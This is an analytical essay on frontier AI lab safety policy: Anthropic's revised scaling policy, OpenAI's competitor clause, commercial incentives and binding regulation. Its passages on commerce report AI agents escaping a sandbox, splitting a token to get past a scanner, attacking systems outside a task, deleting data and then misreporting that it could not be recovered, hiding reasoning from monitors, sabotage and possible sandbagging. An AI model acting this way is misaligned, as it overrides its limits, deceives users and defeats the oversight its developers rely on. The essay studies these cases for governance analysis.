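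Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9), not 18. Progress that holds steady doesn't count, even if it would have slowed badly without AI's help.

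### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every lab does. If one developer stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but said it wanted to prepare for it.

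Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argues in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that hard thresholds had begun to distort the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he expected it to grow.

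The evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is also much less clear than the original policy assumed. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models were of little use to someone trying to make a bioweapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Wet-lab studies, in which people attempt real laboratory work with a model's help, take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results are ready, according to Anthropic (2026). Karnofsky expects labs to spend a long time unable to prove either safety or danger. He thinks that a company that stopped during that time would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

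Karnofsky's remaining argument is that the old policy motivated staff well only when its goals were within reach. Making models resistant to jailbreaks took cooperation from many departments, and he believes Anthropic would have done it less well without the policy. ASL-4 had no such effect, because people generally took it to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to provide that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the deadline came late.

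Of these reasons, the distorted incentive seems the strongest, because it would apply even to a lab with no rivals. But a lab could also address it by keeping the duty to pause and letting an assessor with no stake in the company decide whether a model had crossed a line. Karnofsky answers that outside review is still experimental. Suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become donors to those organisations. That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on outside reviewers in 2026, but a weaker reason to remove the duty to pause, which they might one day enforce.

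### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. Other critics said that people had chosen jobs because of the commitment, and that employees had presented the policy to outsiders as binding. They argued that a company that can rewrite a rule whenever its leaders dislike the result has only described its current intentions.

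Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to its policy, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he points out that the policy always allowed revision and had an escape clause. He also says that he and the other designers of such policies never counted on a voluntary pause, and that they mainly wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to try out rules that governments could later adopt.

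The escape clause is a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic never invoked it. Doing so would have meant identifying a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, also called for a company using the exception to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead removed the obligation before having to meet it. Karnofsky prefers that to waiting, because dropping the promise at the last moment would have taught other labs that they could scrap theirs as soon as they became inconvenient. He has a point about the signal to other labs, but anyone who had relied on the promise lost it without the evidence about rivals that the exception required.

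He also says that revision is far from easy, noting that he began pressing for this one in February 2025 and it took a year. A process this slow protects a promise from a hasty executive, but not from leaders who agree on the change and can wait a year for it.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but became more positive. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies release anyway would draw much less attention. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new reports, especially on internal models.

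Their first practical complaint was that Anthropic could have added promises that were easy to keep and didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Their second was that if no lab can act alone, the company should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Karnofsky himself agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies." Amodei has since outlined legislation and called for labs to slow down together, which partly answers the second complaint.

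### When a lone pause lowers the total risk

Whether Anthropic was right on the substance depends on what other labs would do while it paused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic adds 4 points of catastrophic risk and all other labs together add 10. If Anthropic pauses, its 4 points disappear, but the other labs' 10 may rise because they gain customers and researchers, hurry to exploit the gap, or lose the benefit of Anthropic's safety research.

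A lone pause lowers the total risk only if it removes more risk than it adds elsewhere. In this example, the total starts at 14, so the pause helps if the others' risk rises to 12, does harm if it rises to 15, and makes no difference to the total at 14.

Nobody would know the outcome in advance, so the odds matter too. Suppose the others rise to 15 with probability p, and to 12 otherwise. The expected total after a pause is then 12 + 3p, which is below 14 whenever p is less than two-thirds. On these numbers, someone who thought a rise to 15 somewhat more likely than not should still favour a pause.

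Anthropic's share of the risk is also unlikely to stay at 4 points. The old promise applied only when the company had a model with dangerous abilities and lacked the safeguards for it, and its share would then be unusually high. If it were 8 points, the total would be 18, and a pause would help even if the others' share rose to 15. Anyone defending the decision to drop the promise must therefore argue that rivals would respond most dangerously when Anthropic's own model was most dangerous. They might, since the prize would be larger, but Karnofsky gives no number for their response and leaves its size to judgment.

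There is little evidence about that size. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he doesn't name them. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause hurt it competitively supports the claim that pausing sets a lab back, but doesn't show that pausing makes the world more dangerous. When a customer moves from one lab to another, the risk goes up only if the new lab is less careful or uses the extra revenue to go faster.

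Close competition weakens both the case for pausing alone and the case against it. If rivals are only weeks behind, a lone pause delays the arrival of a dangerous capability by only weeks. The pause also gives those rivals little advantage, because they would have had the capability within weeks anyway. A pause does the most harm when it gives the lead to a much less careful lab, so the risk depends on which company is in second place.

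There is better evidence that labs copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and others followed. Some also copied its use of classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with biological weapons. Amodei says recruiting is one way practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has reason to think well of his own strategy, but the spread of the frameworks is documented.

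That record also counts against withdrawing the promise. Most of the frameworks that METR compared included conditions for halting development. If labs copied the strict version, they may copy the loose one too. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would cite Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. In the invented numbers, suppose Anthropic stays at 4 points but its looser example raises the others from 10 to 13. The total becomes 17, which is worse than either outcome of the pause. The calculation therefore has to include influence as well as replacement, because the influence that Amodei claims for a leading lab also applies when the lab lowers its standards.

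### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has made its safeguards depend on its rivals'. A clause added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

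The last condition sets a limit that can move. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30, the condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. If the rival then fell to 10, OpenAI could drop to 11. Two labs that both had this clause could not push each other's safeguards lower, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. The least careful lab without the clause would set the limit for both. In practice, the requirement not to raise the overall risk may be the tighter restraint, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

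Competitor clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. This comparison is sensible for a single decision. If five equally capable models can already explain how to grow a pathogen, a sixth may add little. But risk can build up over repeated releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every lab may release a model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. After ten such releases, the risk could reach 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, even though every release obeyed the rule and nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable.

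Labs also have a reason to make their own contribution look small. Williams and Freund saw this as a drawback of keeping both the pause promise and its escape clause, because Anthropic could then have proceeded only by arguing that its models made little difference.

A fixed point of comparison prevents the upward creep, and Anthropic uses one in part of its policy. When it asks whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so rivals' later releases can't make the model's added risk look smaller. Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small.

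If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must both approve the Risk Report. Where the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements put the company's reasoning on record but still allow it to go ahead.

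Version 3.0 also reversed the old escape clause. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to tighten them in certain cases. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

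The promises to delay will rarely apply. In a close race, a lab will almost never have clear evidence that no competitor is near, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from its duty to match the careful ones. Karnofsky thinks these provisions have little upside or downside as written and mainly signal intentions. He notes that labs know little about each other's safeguards or the models their rivals use internally. More openness between labs would strengthen the provisions without any change to their wording.

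### The threshold and the share sale

In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic twice amended its prospectus (the document that tells investors about a company's business and risks) to address the automated-research threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

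Karnofsky had named the old policy's counterpart to this threshold as one that would have forced a pause or slowdown. The two definitions differ, so the old rule might not have applied on the same day. But the announcement fits his prediction that a company will be franker about danger when frankness doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic announced the finding nine days before its shares began trading, when a mandatory pause would have been extraordinarily expensive. (It also had a legal motive, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can face lawsuits.)

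The finding did not require a halt under the new policy either. It called for the measures in the last row of the table: fuller records of development work, alignment testing, security projects and an externally reviewed Risk Report. Anthropic would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead of everyone else or if all its competitors at that level could show they were safe.

METR, an outside group with access to internal data and staff, had just found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions made the study harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help others go faster.

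This acceleration is a problem for the replacement argument, which assumes that the careful lab merely keeps its place in a race that others would run anyway. A lab that doubles its speed also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the old policy's, under which missing safeguards for a particular model were enough.

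The founders told investors that safe development might require a slower pace, especially when AI itself is driving the progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report on the filings. The prospectus also acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported. These warnings give managers some protection if shareholders later complain about a delay, since the shareholders bought knowing one was possible, but the warnings don't oblige anyone to slow down.

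Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, had organised a public statement against the company's risk-taking the day before. Habryka told reporters he worried that a public listing would increase the pressure on Anthropic to protect its lead. The company's managers would have to resist that pressure largely by choice, because the current policy no longer includes the promise that might have required them to.

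## The case that selling AI products makes labs safer

Customers and investors can also push a lab towards caution. A lab that wants to sell AI to banks and hospitals needs models that follow instructions, and people who use a model every day find faults that its makers missed. If these effects are strong enough, a lab that shifts from pure research to products becomes safer.

Some sceptics claim more broadly that a lab's strategy hardly affects the chance of catastrophe, because the labs exaggerate the danger or because the people and institutions that use AI can contain the damage. This could be true even if the labs were badly run, because it is a claim about the technology and the world around it.

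### Learning from release

OpenAI's main argument for selling its models as it develops them is its argument for iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers would then learn little about AGI from earlier systems, so it made sense to treat even weak models with great caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had earlier also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

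Selling a model can reveal rare faults that a lab's own tests would probably miss. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. A lab that tests it on 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while a million customer tasks would produce it about a hundred times. If the harm is a deleted file, engineers can study those cases and fix the next model. But even one case would be catastrophic if the harm is a pandemic, so iterative deployment works only if small failures come before large ones and have the same causes.

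OpenAI's most detailed example comes from inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post them there. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

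OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

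This is good evidence for gradual use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, so a nonprofit with no customers could have learned the same lessons. Defenders of commerce can reply that millions of customers will try things that employees never think of. That is true, but if a product has a dangerous fault, millions of people also have access to it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's statement for a different reason. He argued that it tilts OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence will often be missing, for the reasons Karnofsky gave when he defended Anthropic's new policy. The statement does say that if a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may limit it to trusted users or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

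### What customers and courts punish

AI products have already failed business customers many times. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who spent days building software with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had written his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. At Amazon, an AI coding tool deleted and rebuilt a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Any company that sells such agents has a strong commercial reason to prevent similar failures.

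Customers can punish a failure only if they notice it, know who was responsible and can switch to another provider. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and the victims of an engineered pandemic could not respond by cancelling a subscription. Customers may also pay for the same quality that makes a model dangerous. OpenAI says its long-running model both succeeded on hard problems and escaped its restrictions because it was persistent.

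Lawsuits can, in principle, protect people who never bought anything, but the clearest cases so far involve customers. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong advice about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay. Such a ruling puts only indirect pressure on the maker of a model, because the business that used the chatbot paid. The article also gives a harder example, in which a personal assistant agent finds a server closed for maintenance, hacks into it to sign its user up for a class, and leaks other people's data. This case is harder because the developer, the cloud company, the business that offers the agent and the user each control only part of what happened.

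Most such claims would rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether this standard is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. A lab could then take every customary precaution, cause serious damage and owe nothing. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, however, predicts that juries may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) argues that liability could restrain AI companies, but that the law has to change first.

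Even a perfect liability law could give a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when its shares began trading, has models with a 0.1% chance of causing $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the danger would be worth the cost to the public but not to the shareholders. Compulsory insurance, or penalties for taking the risk before anything goes wrong, could narrow the gap between the company's interests and the public's.

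Revenue can also pay for safety measures that a charity could hardly afford. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every customer session in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, at a "significant compute cost". But managers still have to choose to spend revenue on safety, and OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of chips while the company was growing quickly.

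### Fewer visible faults, less readable reasoning

The best evidence for the commercial argument comes from comparing Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which each model does office work in realistic software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI counted an outcome as misaligned if the model caused harm that the user had not intended, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

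Sol had a misaligned outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. OpenAI then repeated the test with a confirmation policy, which instructs the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. Ordinary users get this policy by default.

| Misaligned outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
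| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

(The rates for particular harms are presumably shares of the tasks that tested for them, since one of them exceeds the overall rate.)

For most users, the relevant improvement is from 8.0% to 3.0%, which is smaller than the headline improvement but still large. The confirmation policy cut Sol's rate by more than half without any change to the model. Paying customers would complain about exactly these faults, and OpenAI reduced them sharply from one model to the next.

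Astra also did better than Sol on tests that more closely resembled the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in a system outside the task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a monitor flagged 73 serious misaligned actions by Sol and 34 by Astra.

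A lower failure rate does not necessarily mean fewer failures. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. If customers gave the model twice as much work because it had improved, they would see roughly as many flags as before. OpenAI encouraged something like this when it launched Astra, telling customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence.

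Outside testers were more cautious about the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the model's runs contained remarks showing that it knew or suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, including by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute was still investigating whether Astra behaved this way because it realised the targets were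 not real.

Astra's visible behaviour improved, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI uses a second model to check Astra's chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. That record is often shorter than Sol's, and sometimes nearly empty, so the monitor has less evidence to check.

Astra can also control its written reasoning when asked. OpenAI had each model solve a problem while following an odd rule about that reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. A model that can do this could, if it had a reason to, do harmful work while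 its written reasoning looked harmless.

OpenAI also told Astra to sabotage parts of a copy of its systems while doing a legitimate coding job. A specialised monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, which would have alerted the security team at once. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, is even harder to detect. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

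OpenAI replies that most of these failures occurred when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break rules. It regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. But OpenAI's confidence in Astra's alignment comes from tests, and reading the model's reasoning is one of the few ways to find out whether it is behaving well only because it knows it is in a test. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not say what the limit is.

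Nobody has shown that commercial pressure made Astra's reasoning less readable. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning, and is quite confident that a change in the model's design did not cause this. But the market is unlikely to correct the problem, because customers may well prefer shorter reasoning, which is cheaper and quicker, and they cannot tell that a monitor at OpenAI has become less reliable.

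### Holding back Mythos Preview

Commercial labs do not always put sales first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone, saying the model was too powerful for public release. It gave access under a programme called Project Glasswing, for use in defensive cybersecurity. According to The Techtual Talk's *Claude Mythos changed Cybersecurity forever*, the model had found thousands of critical flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, some of them decades old, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work. Anyone who knew of such a flaw before the software's makers did could use it to break in, so there was good reason to let defenders look first.

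The defenders seem to have used the time. The writer Gwern's *'Claude Mythos AI' directory* lists a post about using the model to make the Firefox browser more secure, and notes that it found more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

*Is Anthropic's Mythos genuinely "too powerful" to release* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that some researchers suspected a marketing ploy. Calling a product too powerful to sell does bring a company a lot of free publicity. But the Firefox bugs suggest that the capability was real, and Anthropic did give up sales in the meantime. It is unclear how much it gave up, because it had other models to sell and a later model in the series, Mythos 5.2, was on general release by November.

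The episode shows that a commercial lab can resist the temptation to sell. It's weaker evidence that commerce makes labs careful, because Anthropic acted against its immediate commercial interest. Defenders can argue that the company was protecting its long-term reputation with business customers, or that only a lab with other income could afford to wait. Either may be true, but a lab with less money, or one whose rival was about to release an equally capable model, would have found the decision much harder.

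Neither a restricted release nor customers' complaints can prevent harm done during training or testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledges this danger and responds by using the same gradual approach inside the company. Since the break-in, it has extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in training and testing, and it now requires a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. These measures are sensible, but they depend on managers' decisions about internal safety rather than on anything customers can see or buy.

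### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed version of the view that society can contain AI's dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but object to treating it as a separate species or a coming superintelligence. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called worries about threats to humanity valid, but said that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a large effect on the world, which he expects to take decades.

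If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the protection against AI lies outside the labs. Their March 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property" compares a model that no one can misuse to a computer that no one can use for bad things. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence. On this view, a lab that loosens its safety framework removes only one defence among many. Narayanan and Kapoor also welcomed the change of strategy that worries the labs' critics, in an August 2024 essay titled "AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good."

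Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts the danger on more technical grounds. He calls large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 report in the French publication Alliancy. If he is right, changes in strategy at today's labs would not bring AGI closer. But a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything. Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step.

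The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The admission about precautions weakens the commercial argument most. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that one of the richest companies in the industry had not applied them.

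They stand by much of the rest. They see the incidents as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. They also put more faith in control, meaning safeguards that limit what a model can do even if it is misaligned, than in further work on alignment. Astra's results partly support this view, since monitors that could see its actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only its reasoning. But the results also suggest that models may get better at hiding their misbehaviour.

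The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, had already rejected several of these ideas in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. The dispute over speed matters most inside the labs. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system, but a lab can use its latest model for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or cautious institutions. The bottlenecks that Narayanan describes would slow AI's effects on the wider economy much more than they would slow its use inside labs.

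Kapoor and Narayanan would not leave safety to the market. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies organise their safety work, which they consider an important way to slow frontier AI development and stop labs from moving fast and breaking things.

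## The case for rules that bind every lab

Kapoor and Narayanan look to policymakers, and so do many people who think a lab's intentions matter less than the rules it shares with its rivals. On this view, Anthropic's dropped pause commitment and OpenAI's competitor clause are what to expect from companies in a close race, whoever runs them.

### Two labs and a shared risk

In a hypothetical example, two labs compete for profits of $10 billion a year. If both are careful or both rush, they get $5 billion each. If only one rushes, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each lab that rushes also makes a catastrophe more likely, which adds $2 billion to each lab's expected losses.

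| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each lab gets 1 more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each by holding back. Economists call this a collective action problem because everyone would gain if all held back, but no one gains by holding back alone.

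A fine of more than 1 for rushing would make caution the better choice for both labs. Neither would then pay the fine, and each would be better off by 4 than before. A lab can therefore sincerely want regulation while refusing to be cautious alone. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than 2.

The argument depends on labs bearing only part of the harm they might cause. If each lab expected to lose 4 instead of 2 whenever either of them rushed, caution would be the better choice whatever the other did, and nobody would need a rule. Caution by A alone still has some value to the public, since the added risk is half as large when only B rushes as when both do. But A then earns nothing, and its investors are unlikely to accept that for long.

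*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of different kinds of AI governance, reaches a similar conclusion about the real labs. It rates their voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six measures and strained on the other two, and argues that when one lab weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* likewise argues that the problem is a failure of coordination, which more goodwill or transparency would not fix.

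### What supporters of voluntary policies expected

Some of the people who promoted safety frameworks never thought they would be enough. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group that METR grew out of, argued in 2023 that a very good framework could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. But he doubted that every developer would adopt one or that there would be adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Even a tenfold reduction could leave a danger that no private company should impose on the world. He supported voluntary policies largely because he expected them to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers working practices to copy. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

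Anthropic took the same position in *The case for targeted regulation*, where it described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* said Anthropic's and OpenAI's early frameworks were worth encouraging but too vague and not cautious enough to replace public policy. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* warned that companies could violate such policies without serious repercussions and that the profit motive could erode them.

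The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, called voluntary commitments vague and rarely constraining. He also worried that if labs publish alarming test results, release the model anyway, and no harm follows, opponents of regulation can cite the earlier alarm as a reason to ignore the next one. By this reasoning, testing without consequences can make later rules harder to pass, the opposite of what Christiano hoped.

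So far there is evidence for both. California and New York now legally require safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary, much as Christiano expected. But both states let each lab write most of its own framework.

### What the law requires now

The mildest binding rule requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

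| Law | Main duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
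| EU AI Act, with fines for these developers since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a lab to keep its current promises but lets it change them. A lab that rewrites its framework only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it did not prevent the change.

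The American fines are also very small for these companies. Anthropic's share sale raised about 81,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. In the two-lab example, such a fine would not change either lab's choice, although a lab that broke the law might also face private lawsuits and lose business customers. The European fine rises with a company's revenue, so a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

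The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is probably the closest thing to a pause commitment backed by a regulator. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strength of the commitment depends heavily on the Commission's willingness to challenge those criteria.

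### Audits and licensed regulators

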